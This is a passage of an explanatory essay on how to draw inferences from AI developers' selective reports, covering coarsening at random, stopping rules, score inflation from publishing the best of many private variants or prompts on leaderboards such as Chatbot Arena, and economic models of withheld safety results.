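Ordinary conditioning is incorrect even when the developer chooses fairly, once we allow for the possibility that nothing is broken. That possibility adds a fourth equation, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1. Together with the first equation, it implies that p₁ is zero. By the same reasoning, p₂ and p₃ are also zero, which contradicts all four equations. Suppose the four states are equally likely and the developer picks at random among the sound safeguards. After the developer reports that safeguard 2 is sound, ordinary conditioning raises the probability that all three work from 1/4 to 1/3. The correct probability is still 1/4. The developer could have named a sound safeguard in any of the four states, so naming one is no evidence that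 all three work.

Grünwald and Halpern use equations like these to test any set of messages, with one equation for each group of states in which the same messages are true. In many realistic cases there are more equations than messages, and satisfying CAR then often requires giving probability zero to states that the reader had considered possible. With three messages, all of them in use, they find that CAR can hold only if it is certain that (1) all three messages are true, (2) exactly two are true, (3) exactly one is true, or (4) either one particular message alone is true or the other two are both true.

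They also give a procedure that generates every reporting rule satisfying CAR, and no others. The speaker picks a partition of the possible states at random and finds which part contains the true state. The speaker then either reports that part or, with a probability fixed in advance for that part, starts again. The chance of starting again must be the same in every state.

When the developer names a sound safeguard at random, it could be following the procedure by picking one of the three at random and picking again if that one is broken. The chance of having to pick again is 1/3 whichever safeguard is broken. After the auditor asks about safeguard 1, the developer picks only between safeguards 2 and 3. It never has to pick again if safeguard 1 is broken, but it has to half the time if safeguard 2 or 3 is broken. CAR fails because the chance of picking again now depends on which safeguard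 is broken.

Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, proved that, on one definition of robustness, the only robust procedures that satisfy CAR are those that pick a partition at random and discard nothing. Any other procedure can stop satisfying CAR after a small change, such as a slight bias in a coin. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, disagree with that definition because fair coins and dice are common. They generate every CAR rule from lists of messages in which each state is compatible with exactly k entries, and the speaker picks at random among the k entries compatible with the true state. In the coin-tossing example k is 2, but the k required can grow exponentially with the number of states, and for some rules with nine states it is already 34. Nobody would follow a rule like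 that by accident, and Gill and Grünwald agree with Jaeger that such cases must be very rare in practice. A reader of AI reports therefore has two realistic grounds for assuming CAR: the possible messages do not overlap, or something unrelated to the results determined what the developer left out.

### When a developer decides to stop testing

If a developer publishes the complete record of its tests, a Bayesian can often ignore the stopping rule, even if the developer watched the results come in and stopped when it liked them. In the opening example, a safe model passes each test with probability 0.9 and a hazardous model with probability 0.5. Suppose the developer keeps testing until the model has passed three times, then publishes every result: pass, fail, pass, pass.

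The probability of this record is the probability of the four results multiplied by the probability that the developer would continue after each of the first three and stop after the fourth. Those decisions depend only on results that the reader can see, so they are equally probable for a safe model and a hazardous one, and they cancel in the likelihood ratio. What remains is

(0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) / 0.5⁴ = 0.0729/0.0625 = 1.17

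With even prior odds, the probability that the model is safe becomes 0.54. It would be the same if the developer had planned four tests from the start. A classical significance test can give different answers in the two cases because it also depends on results that could have occurred but did not.

This is an instance of a general property of coarsening at random (CAR). *On the Testability of the CAR Assumption* (Cator, 2004) shows that under CAR the probability of the data splits into two factors, one for the quantity of interest and one for how the data reached the observer. Anyone comparing hypotheses about the quantity of interest can ignore the second factor.

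The cancellation fails if the developer publishes only part of the record. If it tests until the first pass and reports only that pass, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1, because both safe and hazardous models will eventually pass. The cancellation also fails if the decision to stop depends on something unpublished. Two passes in a row normally have a likelihood ratio of 0.81/0.25 = 3.24 in favour of safety. But if the developer stopped there because of a worrying internal finding, which happens with probability 0.6 for hazardous models and 0.2 for safe ones, the ratio falls to 3.24 × 0.2/0.6 = 1.08, even though the published record is complete and accurate.

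### Can the data show that CAR is false?

If the number of states is finite, a reader cannot check CAR from a developer's reports alone, however many they collect. Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997) proved this in *Coarsening at random* and summarized it as "CAR is everything". Whatever the frequencies of the different messages, some combination of state probabilities and a CAR reporting rule would produce them.

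Suppose the auditor repeats the safeguards inquiry at a thousand companies. Half say that safeguard 2 is sound and half say that safeguard 3 is sound. Someone who believes CAR holds can explain these figures by supposing that safeguard 1 never fails. In that case the two messages were never both true, so no company had a choice about what to say. But the reports fit equally well with the explanation that safeguard 1 always fails and each company tosses a coin to choose its message.

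Once the auditor learns from inspections that safeguard 1 fails a third of the time, they can reject both explanations. They don't need the thousand reports to do this, because no reporting rule that uses both messages satisfies CAR at that failure rate. Grünwald and Halpern describe this situation as "sometimes CAR is nothing". This slogan is compatible with the other one, which is about what reports alone can refute, because this one also takes into account what the reader already believes about the world.

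Knowing what form the reports must take can also make coarsening at random (CAR) testable. Cator considers patients who each visit a doctor once, between times 0 and 1, and learn whether a disease has already begun. In this setting, CAR means that the time of the visit is independent of the time of onset. If CAR holds, the share of all patients who visit in the first half of the period and are already ill, times the share who visit in the second half and are still healthy, cannot exceed 1/16. A larger product would therefore rule out CAR.

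The same bound would apply to developers who each test a model once during training and report whether a dangerous capability has appeared. If 40% of the reports described early tests that found the capability and 40% described late tests that did not, the product would be 0.16. This is above the bound, so readers could conclude that the timing of the tests was related to the results. A product below the bound would prove much less. Cator stresses that such data can sometimes refute CAR but never verify it.

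A test that rejects CAR doesn't measure how badly CAR fails or how much bias results. For example, *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) proposes such a test for studies that use group averages to learn about individuals. In these studies, CAR implies that the average outcome changes linearly with the make-up of the group, once the analyst allows for other characteristics, so a curved relationship is evidence against CAR.

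### Does conditioning need a protocol?

In a 1985 article, the statistician Glenn Shafer took the stricter position that conditioning on an event is legitimate only if a protocol had already singled out that event as one of the things we might learn. Shafer (2021), in *Comment*, restates the argument by picturing a protocol as a tree, with a branch for each thing we could learn at each step. Suppose a developer has agreed to run five tests in order and report each result as it comes. The tree has 31 branching points and 32 endpoints, and a reader following the reports is always at one of these points. But someone might try to condition on any of the 2³², or more than four billion, sets of endpoints. One of those sets represents knowing only that the model passed at least one test, which doesn't correspond to any point on the tree.

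Shafer's reason comes from the betting argument that usually justifies conditioning. In Bruno de Finetti's version, you name a price today for a ticket that pays 1 if safeguard 1 has failed, and you refund the price if safeguard 2 turns out to be broken. To avoid a sure loss, you must charge (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. That price is right for a conditional bet made before the developer speaks. The argument does not show that 1/2 is still fair after the developer has chosen to tell you that safeguard 2 is sound. If the developer picks at random when it has a choice of what to report, the fair price at that point is 1/3.

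Bayesians commonly reply that we should condition on everything we have learned, including the fact that we learned it. Shafer answers that this already requires a protocol, because the model must then specify what we will and won't learn in every circumstance. He calls it "deceptive" to leave this requirement implicit, since once we state it we often find that we can't meet it. Both sides would give the same answer in the safeguards example if they knew a. They disagree about whether probability theory offers a usable method when nobody knows a, and Shafer's position seems stronger, at least for reports from a company whose reporting habits are unknown.

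Shafer also softened his demand for a protocol in the 1992 response, where he allowed that conditioning without one can be persuasive if there was no systematic bias in the choice of information. He wanted to make this condition more precise, but the only obvious way was to suppose that somebody had drawn a partition at random, which would bring back the missing protocol. Drawing a partition at random is the same procedure as choosing a sensor by lot, one of the few natural ways to satisfy CAR.

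A later argument replaces the protocol with a judgement about what else we learned. Shafer (2010), in *A Betting Interpretation for Probabilities and Dempster-Shafer Degrees of Belief*, starts from the idea that probabilities are good if no opponent who bets against them can multiply the money at risk by a large factor. Suppose an opponent waits until we learn A and then buys tickets on B at the conditional price. The opponent could have obtained the same payoffs earlier, at no net cost, by buying tickets on "A and B" and selling the right number of tickets on A. So if the original probabilities were safe from such an opponent, the conditional one is too. The proof works only if we learned nothing else along with A that would help the opponent.

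In the safeguards example, the opponent does have such help. If the developer chooses at random when it can, an opponent who hears "safeguard 2 is sound" and bets at even odds that safeguard 3 is broken will win two times in three. The auditor would have to believe that the developer's choice of what to say was uninformative to judge that nothing else relevant came with the message, and that is very close to believing CAR. This is hard to believe of a company with a commercial interest in the answer. Shafer warned in 1992 that people who condition on whatever information comes along may be open to manipulation by those who supply it.

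### Reports that come as probabilities

Some reports give probabilities instead of facts, such as a probability of 0.8 that a model has a dangerous capability. In Jeffrey conditioning, the reader adopts the reported probability for each part of a partition (here, that the model has the capability or that it lacks it) and keeps their existing conditional probabilities given each part. If the reader thinks that criminals would misuse the model with probability 0.5 if it has the capability and 0.1 if it does not, their new probability of misuse is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

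Grünwald and Halpern show that this update is correct under a version of coarsening at random (CAR). The message must be equally probable in every state within a given part of the partition, and the probabilities it reports must be accurate. If evaluators are more likely to publish a figure of 0.8 after seeing signs of actual misuse, 0.42 is too low.

When the message gives conditional probabilities, or probabilities for overlapping events, Jeffrey's method may not apply. A common substitute is to minimise relative entropy, which means choosing, from all the distributions that agree with the message, the one closest to the prior on a particular measure of distance. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's Judy Benjamin problem shows how this can go wrong. Judy is lost in a region with two halves, Red and Blue, each with a headquarters area and a second area. She thinks she is equally likely to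 be in any of the four areas. Her headquarters radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in its headquarters area, and then the radio fails.

The message seems to concern only where Judy would be if she were in Red territory. Yet minimising relative entropy raises the probability that she is in Blue territory from 0.50 to about 0.53. Any odds other than even would raise it, so Judy, like the auditor, could predict the direction of the change before hearing the odds. Grove and Halpern built a sophisticated space for the problem in which the probability of Blue stays at 1/2, and Seidenfeld proved that no sophisticated space gives the same answer as minimising relative entropy.

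Grünwald and Halpern find the same failure in simpler cases, where there are two possible messages and each gives probabilities for the same two overlapping events. Unless the problem reduces to Jeffrey conditioning, minimising relative entropy cannot give the right answer for both messages. It does much better when the message is an average over many outcomes. Its answer is then close to the one from the sophisticated space, provided that the speaker would have reported the average whatever its value.

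## How much does picking the best of many private runs raise a score?

Ordinary conditioning can go wrong when a developer chooses among several true reports. A reader can calculate the size of the error for one common kind of choice, in which the developer tests several variants of a model, or runs one variant several times, and publishes only the highest score. This is hidden selection if the developer doesn't say how many scores there were. The highest score usually reflects some luck as well as merit, so a reader who takes it at face value will tend to overestimate the variant's ability.

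### The expected maximum

Suppose a developer has k variants of a model, all equally good, with a true score of μ. A measured score differs from μ because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. Let s be the standard deviation of this error. Two variants of one model find many of the same questions hard, so their errors are correlated. Call the correlation r. If the errors follow a normal distribution and r is not negative, we can split each score into a shared part and a separate part:

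score of variant i = μ + s√r × F + s√(1 − r) × εᵢ

F is a single standard normal draw that affects every variant equally, and each εᵢ is an independent draw for one variant. Since F raises or lowers all the scores together, it has no influence on which variant wins. The developer ends up publishing the variant with the largest εᵢ. F is zero on average, so the published score exceeds μ by an average of

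inflation = s × √(1 − r) × E(k)

where E(k) is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal draws. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for 100.

A model that answers half of 1,100 questions correctly has a standard error s of roughly 1.5 percentage points. With that error, the best of 27 variants will score on average about 3 points too high if their errors are independent, and about 1.5 points too high if the correlation r between their errors is 0.75.

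| Variants tested | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 27 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of variants. Going from 27 variants to 100 adds less than a point, so a reader who can only guess at k may still get a useful estimate. A wrong guess about r can matter more. A larger benchmark reduces the inflation, because quadrupling the number of questions halves s.

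If the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the same as the errors, and the errors are independent. The best of 27 will then score about 4.2 points above the average variant. Half of that gain is luck, and the other half comes from picking a better variant.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known case of private testing comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each model's strength from its wins, its losses and its opponents' strength. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,864 contests between January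 and March 2025, and asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before the company released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten private variants and Amazon seven. These counts rely on the models' answers about their own origin, which can be wrong, and 14 other private models couldn't be attributed to anyone. Singh and colleagues also had no access to the private variants' final scores, so the count of 27 shows that Meta had many results to choose from, but not how much it gained by choosing.

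Singh and colleagues estimated the possible gain by simulating variants with an average rating of 1200. In their summary, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 raises it by about 50. By the formula above, the first result implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second implies 27. We would need to know which spread is realistic to estimate the effect on the real leaderboard from this simulation.

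They also tried the strategy on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where many of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those margins are 95% intervals, s is about 11 points and two identical models will differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. A developer that always published the better of two such copies would gain about 6 points on average.

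Two variants of Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is more than twice its standard error, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring one.

LMArena, the site's operator, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It wrote that the 100-point figure came from normal distributions with an arbitrary variance, and that in its own analysis 50 private tests with 3,000 votes raised the best score by about 11 points. It also pointed out that the intervals for the two identical copies overlap, and that any provider may test variants privately if the site has capacity, under a policy public since March 2024.

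The operators' figure of 11 points implies an error (s) of about 5 points, less than half the error on Cohere's two copies. With 27 equally good variants, picking the best would inflate the score by about 10 points if the error were the size the operators' figure implies, and by about 22 if it were the size of Cohere's. Both are well below 100 points, but 17 points were enough to move Cohere's model past four others.

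The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. It does not treat the real differences as a problem, because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job". That is a fair answer for someone deciding whether to use the released model, but it is less satisfactory for someone comparing two companies when one submitted its only candidate and the other submitted the voters' favourite out of 27. Singh and colleagues simulated such a case, and the company whose models were weaker on average ranked higher.

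New votes correct well for luck because people cast them after the developer has chosen which model to release. Under LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), a score was "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release, but only if more than ten models had been in private testing at once. The site, now called Arena, has dropped the threshold of ten and marks the score of any model it first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive (Arena, 2026). Providers may still test several variants and see the results privately.

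Arena doesn't state in either policy whether votes from private testing remain in the final score. If they do, and all votes count equally, a model with 3,000 private votes and 2,000 new ones would keep 60% of the points it gained by luck.

### When the number of variants is unknown

A reader who knew k, r and s could subtract the expected inflation from a published score, but readers usually don't know k or r. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore ask how many variants a developer could have tested before its lead over a competitor stopped being statistically convincing. Their approach resembles Rosenthal's file-drawer number, an older tool for judging publication bias.

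The null hypothesis is that none of the developer's k variants is truly better than one particular competitor. If we reject it, we conclude that at least one variant is better, though not necessarily the one the developer published.

The null hypothesis doesn't specify how good each variant is, so Yang and Chen look for the least favourable case, in which luck is most likely to produce a large lead. This happens when every variant is exactly as good as the competitor, because the null hypothesis rules out better variants and worse ones would be less likely to come out far ahead. A lead that is convincing in this case is convincing in all the others.

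The next step is to calculate how often luck alone would produce a lead of a given size. Take each variant's lead over the competitor, divide it by its standard error, and call the result for the published variant z. The leads are correlated because the variants resemble one another and because each lead subtracts the same competitor's score. If two variants' scores have correlation r, and each has correlation b with the competitor's score, the correlation between two leads is

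c = 1 − (1 − r) / (2(1 − b))

Yang and Chen found that b was typically about 0.5 for models from different providers, and in that case c equals r.

As before, we can split each lead into a shared part and a separate part. Let H be the standard normal draw behind the shared part. Once H is fixed, the leads are independent, so the chance that all k of them stay below z is the chance that one of them does, raised to the power k. The chance that at least one lead exceeds z is therefore

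P(z, k) = average over H of { 1 − [ Φ( (z − √c × H) / √(1 − c) ) ]ᵏ }

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x.

To be significant at the 5% level, a developer's lead must be at least 1.64 standard errors if it tested one variant, and 2.68 if it tested 27 with c = 0.56. The Bonferroni correction, which is valid whatever the correlation, divides the 5% by 27 and requires 2.90. Yang and Chen calculate that 27 correlated variants need the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the variants are.

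Finally, they take z from the leaderboard and find the largest k for which P(z, k) is still at most 5%. Repeating this for different values of r produces a sensitivity curve. If the curve is at 17 when r is 0.56, the lead remains convincing for up to 17 variants, provided that every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56. An average correlation of 0.56 is not enough, because a family of near-copies may include one very different variant, which gives the developer another good chance of a lucky score.

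A value of 17 doesn't show how many variants the developer tested, which could be one or a hundred. The curve also can't refute a claim. Even if a lead would no longer be convincing with 27 variants, the model may still be better than its competitor, and the developer may have tested no other variants, so Yang and Chen label no claim "refuted". To turn the curve into a probability, a reader would still have to judge how many variants the developer probably tested.

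### Why the correlation must come from the ranked score

Yang and Chen show that estimating r from how often two variants of a public model answer the same questions correctly can be very misleading. They trained five variants of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 mathematics problems. The typical correlation between two variants was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions, but 0.46 for the plain average of the two benchmark results, which is the score a leaderboard would rank.

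The two results differ because the calculations weight the benchmarks differently. GSM8K contains only 9% of the questions, so the pooled figure mostly reflects MMLU. The ranked score gives both accuracies equal weight, but GSM8K's is noisier because it is based on fewer questions, so GSM8K accounts for about 91% of the chance variation in that score. The variants' correlation was 0.94 on MMLU and only 0.40 on GSM8K. Weighting these correlations by number of questions gives 0.89, while weighting them by each benchmark's share of the chance variation gives 0.45, close to what Yang and Chen measured.

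For 27 variants and an s of 1.5 points, a correlation of 0.90 implies an inflation of 0.9 points, while a correlation of 0.46 implies 2.2 points. A reader who used the pooled correlation of 0.90 would therefore underestimate the inflation by more than half.

The correlation of 0.46 describes what would happen if somebody replaced the individual questions with similar ones. But MMLU's 57 subjects could also have been different. When Yang and Chen allowed for this by resampling whole subjects, the correlation for the ranked score rose to 0.92. A reader therefore has to decide which kind of chance matters before choosing a value of r.

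### An audit of a leaderboard

Yang and Chen applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by their average accuracy on six benchmarks. In the leaderboard's first version, they found 394 cases in which a model ranked directly above one from a different provider. Only three of these leads passed even the ordinary test, which ignores hidden selection. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, about a tenth of what that test requires.

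Hidden selection isn't needed to explain the other 391 leads, because the leaderboard had too few questions to separate the models. *The Leaderboard Lottery* reaches a similar conclusion about the top of the rankings. In simulations based on the second version of the same leaderboard, the top-ranked model was truly the best at most 58% of the time when the prompts varied.

The three leads that passed belonged to the models ranked first, second and third. Yang and Chen then supposed that each provider had tested 27 variants with correlations of at least 0.56. Under that assumption, the third-ranked model's lead of 1.81 standard errors no longer passed, and it would have failed with only three variants. The second-ranked model was so similar to its competitor that the formula didn't apply, but its lead of 3.26 standard errors was large enough to pass the Bonferroni correction.

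The first-ranked model had a lead of 2.61, and here the verdict depends on the correlation. Yang and Chen allowed for the fact that an outsider has to estimate both b and the standard error from the published winner's results, which selection may have distorted too. They then obtained these limits:

| Lowest correlation between any two variants | Variants the lead can bear |
|---|---|
| 0.42 | 7 |
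| 0.56 | 8 |
| 0.707 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 100 or more |

The lead would survive 27 variants only if every pair had a correlation of at least 0.849, or 0.689 without the allowance for estimated quantities. Yang and Chen measured the lowest correlation within each of several families of related models, and the highest of these for comparable scores was 0.792. That makes 0.849 look high, but a developer's private variants could resemble one another more closely than public ones do. Nobody outside the company can check this, so the claim to first place remains unsettled if one assumes 27 variants.

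Yang and Chen took the figure of 27 variants from Meta's tests on Chatbot Arena, and there is no evidence that this provider tested that many. Some leads are also large enough that this doesn't matter. In the second version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model led by 3.01 standard errors and passed every form of the test.

### Choosing among prompts

A developer with only one model can still choose among prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (*One prompt is not enough*, 2026) studied this with embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can search texts or group them by meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text. MTEB, the usual benchmark for them, records a score for only one instruction per task and lets developers supply their own.

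Kostiuk and Enevoldsen tested six models on 11 datasets, with about 40 reasonable instructions for each. Most of the published scores were above the model's median score across these instructions. When they gave one model, bge-large, its best instruction for every task and left its competitors with their usual ones, it rose from fifth place to third. Someone who chose the instructions for all six models could put any of them first, including the one that normally came last. This is an upper limit, since developers don't control their competitors' entries on the leaderboard, though a company comparing models in its own report might choose the instructions for all of them.

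A developer can publish a score above the median without having searched for a favourable instruction. It may have trained the model with that instruction, or reported whichever one had worked well during development. Some published scores were unusually low. The models had at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

Part of the gain from picking the best prompt may be a real improvement, but only for people who use that prompt. The rest is luck on the particular questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) measures this luck for two small language models on three text-classification tasks. On one task, the best of 100 prompts scored 8.8 points higher on the 100 questions used to pick it than it would on new questions.

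The same study estimates that pools of 105 to 111 prompts behaved like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, and that correcting for the full number did more harm than making no correction. But these estimates are hard to reconcile with the 8.8 points. With 100 questions, s is at most 5 points, so the best of 3.5 independent prompts should gain less than 5 points. So the effective number of prompts is probably only a rough guide.

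### Tuning on the benchmark's feedback

Yang and Chen's guarantee covers only variants that the developer fixed before seeing any scores. Many developers use each round of scores to decide what to try next. A tuning program might write 20 prompts, keep the best, and write 20 more like it. The second batch shares whatever made the first winner suit the benchmark's questions, so the 40 prompts are not 40 draws around the same average, and the expected maximum of such draws doesn't describe the result. The number of prompts also doesn't measure how far the search has adapted to the benchmark.

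Developers can also train a model on the feedback. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model, drawing 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, the versions beat a fixed opponent 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time. On MMLU, the version with the most Arena data did slightly worse than the version with none. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on the live site. But the experiment does show that a model can improve a lot on one kind of test without improving on another.

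*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SIREN for reporting scores after such a search. Once the tuning program has produced a shortlist of prompts or other settings, the evaluator freezes the shortlist and takes a set of questions that the program has never used. The evaluator randomly splits these questions in two, uses one half to decide how much weight each candidate should get, and scores the weighted mixture on the other half. SIREN repeats this with different splits and averages the results. To calculate a margin of error, it randomly reweights the questions, taking into account that each question can affect both the candidates' weights and the score.

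The researchers tested SIREN on mathematics and law questions with 11 open-weight models and two tuning programs. For comparison, they scored every candidate on all the new questions and reported the highest result. On average, this result was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and the program.

Only part of that gap is luck. The reference value is the score of SIREN's weighted mixture, and the weights barely favour the better candidates. For example, two prompts with accuracies of 30% and 40% would get weights of 47.5% and 52.5%. The winner therefore beats the reference partly because it is better than the average candidate. Zhang and colleagues also removed the luck by choosing a winner on one half of the questions and scoring it on the other. Averaged over repeated splits, this lowered the result by 0.7 to 0.9 points, which is a better estimate of how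 much luck had added than the full gap is.

This estimate leaves out any adaptation to the questions during the search, because the tuning program hadn't seen them. The error could be larger if a developer tunes a system and reports its score on the same questions. SIREN's guarantees apply only to the finished search, so they don't cover how the result might change if the developer ran the search again. Outsiders can't use the method on a published score unless they have the shortlist and unused questions.

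## What should be inferred from a result that is missing?

Developers had disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 prominent agents in the AI Agent Index. Economists have studied this kind of silence since the early 1980s, mostly in cases where sellers know how good their product is and buyers don't. They first concluded that buyers should treat silence as the worst possible news. That conclusion depends on several assumptions that AI reporting often violates.

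### The unraveling argument

Suppose a developer has tested a model and obtained a safety score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The developer wants readers to think the score is high. It can publish the score or say nothing, but it can't publish a false one.

If readers draw no conclusion from silence, they will estimate a silent developer's score at 0.5, the average. Every developer with a score above 0.5 then gains by publishing. Once readers notice that the developers who are still silent all have scores below 0.5, they lower their estimate to 0.25. Developers with scores between 0.25 and 0.5 then gain by publishing, which lowers the average for the rest to 0.125. Each round of this process, which economists call unraveling, halves the estimate, until every developer with a score above 0 has published it.

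The argument goes back to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's version, a salesman with several pieces of data about a product may conceal them or describe them vaguely, but may not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, so the salesman's best policy is to disclose everything. The same reasoning applies to vague claims. If a developer says its model scored "at least 0.6", a sceptical reader should assume exactly 0.6, because a developer with a score of 0.7 would have said "at least 0.7".

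This would be very useful to outsiders if it always worked, because they could deduce the reporting rule from the developer's incentives. But it works only if the results are verifiable, disclosure is free, and readers know that the developer has a result. Readers also have to know which results the developer would like them to believe, and to think about the missing result.

### When there may be no result

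In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that readers know a result exists. In his model, a sender who has evidence can pretend to have none, and a sender who has none can't prove it (Jiang 2022, *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*). A developer with a poor score can therefore pass as one that never ran the test.

Let p be the probability that a developer ran the test, and assume that this doesn't depend on how well the model would have done. Let t be the lowest score that developers publish. If a silent developer has no result, the best estimate of what its model would have scored is 0.5. If it has one, the score lies between 0 and t and averages t/2. A reader who hears nothing should therefore estimate

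[(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A developer with a score of exactly t gains nothing by publishing it and nothing by hiding it, so this estimate must equal t. Solving for t gives

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that a result exists | Lowest published score, and estimate after silence | Chance that a silent developer is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
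| 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.90 |

If half of all developers ran the test, a reader who sees no score from a developer should lower their estimate of that score only from 0.50 to 0.41. Even if 99% ran it, developers that scored below 0.09 can still hide among those that didn't run it. But readers can take any published score at face value, because each developer had at most one score to publish.

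How bad a missing result looks depends mostly on how likely it is that the developer ran the test, and the developer's earlier publications are a good guide to that. A company that reported a benchmark for its last four models and omits it for the fifth probably ran it again. Simula's analysts made this kind of comparison when they noticed that Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination. A missing result means much less if the developer has never mentioned the test and running it would take months of laboratory work.

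### When disclosure is costly

A developer may also stay silent about a result that everybody knows it has because the disclosure costs are too high. Robert Verrecchia analysed such costs in 1983, and *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) lists them among the reasons why unraveling can fail. For an AI developer, they might be the staff time needed to check a report or the loss of a trade secret.

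Suppose every developer has a score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and publishing it is as bad for the developer as a drop of c in readers' estimate of the score. If developers publish only scores above t, the unpublished scores average t/2. A developer with a score of t gets t − c by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when t = 2c. If c is 0.2, developers hide every score below 0.4. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody publishes, and readers learn nothing from a missing score.

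The cutoff of 0.4 is almost the same as in Dye's model when half of the developers ran the test. But a reader should now estimate a silent developer's score at 0.20 instead of 0.41, because every silent developer scored below the cutoff. Two groups of developers could therefore publish the same range of scores even though a reader should estimate quite different scores for the silent developers in each group.

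A developer that cites trade secrets as its reason for not publishing a result may be telling the truth, and the result may still be poor. If publishing would harm every developer equally, those with good results will publish anyway, so a missing result suggests a poor one. But if publishing a good result would harm a developer more than publishing a bad one, as it might when the report would describe a research method that works, the missing result could be a good one.

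### When the alarming result is the attractive one

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and set up a programme to help defenders fix the flaws. Ding (2026) recounts in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* that OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The warning could be both accurate and good advertising, since a model that can find such flaws is an impressive product. News outlets similarly prefer alarming results. Enke (2020) points out in *What You See Is All There Is* that they cover terror attacks but not the days without one.

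Suppose the score between 0 and 1 measures danger instead of safety. A developer that wants its model to look safe will hide high scores, and one that wants it to look powerful will hide low ones. If there is a 50% chance that a result exists, a reader who sees none should raise their estimate of the danger from 0.50 to 0.59 for the first developer and lower it to 0.41 for the second. If that chance is 90%, the estimates should be 0.76 and 0.24.

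Now suppose that half of all developers want to look safe, half want to look powerful, and readers can't tell which are which. Unraveling then never starts, even if everyone knows that every developer has a result. Readers estimate a silent developer's score at 0.5. Developers that want to look safe hide scores above 0.5, and those that want to look powerful hide scores below 0.5. The hidden scores average 0.5, so readers have no reason to change their estimate, and half of all results remain hidden. Monotone reporting, the assumption that developers are at least as likely to publish a better result as a worse one, therefore helps only readers who know which results the developer considers better.

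In Ding's own model, a laboratory may stay silent to protect its research lead, not for marketing reasons. The laboratory has verifiable evidence of a hazard and can publish a warning, which allows defenders to act. But a competitor may conclude from the warning that the laboratory is ahead, and speed up its own research. An advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to lose, so it has a stronger reason to keep quiet about the same hazard.

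In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with evidence of a hazard are advanced. A laboratory gains 4 units from publishing a warning, including an outside reward for reporting, and loses between 0 and 12 units preparing it, with every amount equally likely. The competitor speeds up after 60.6% of warnings, and when it does, an advanced laboratory loses 3 units and a less advanced one loses 1. An advanced laboratory therefore publishes if preparation uses less than 4 − 3 × 0.606 = 2.18 units, and a less advanced one if it uses less than 4 − 0.606 = 3.39. As a result, advanced laboratories publish 2.18/12 = 18.2% of their hazard findings, and less advanced ones publish 3.39/12 = 28.3%.

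Advanced laboratories therefore account for 60% of the published warnings but 73% of the hidden hazards. If laboratories had to publish every finding of a hazard, advanced laboratories would issue 70% of the warnings, so a voluntary warning is weaker evidence of technical progress than a compulsory one with the same content. Silence is only slightly reassuring, since in the example it lowers the probability that a laboratory has evidence of a hazard from 0.20 to 0.16.

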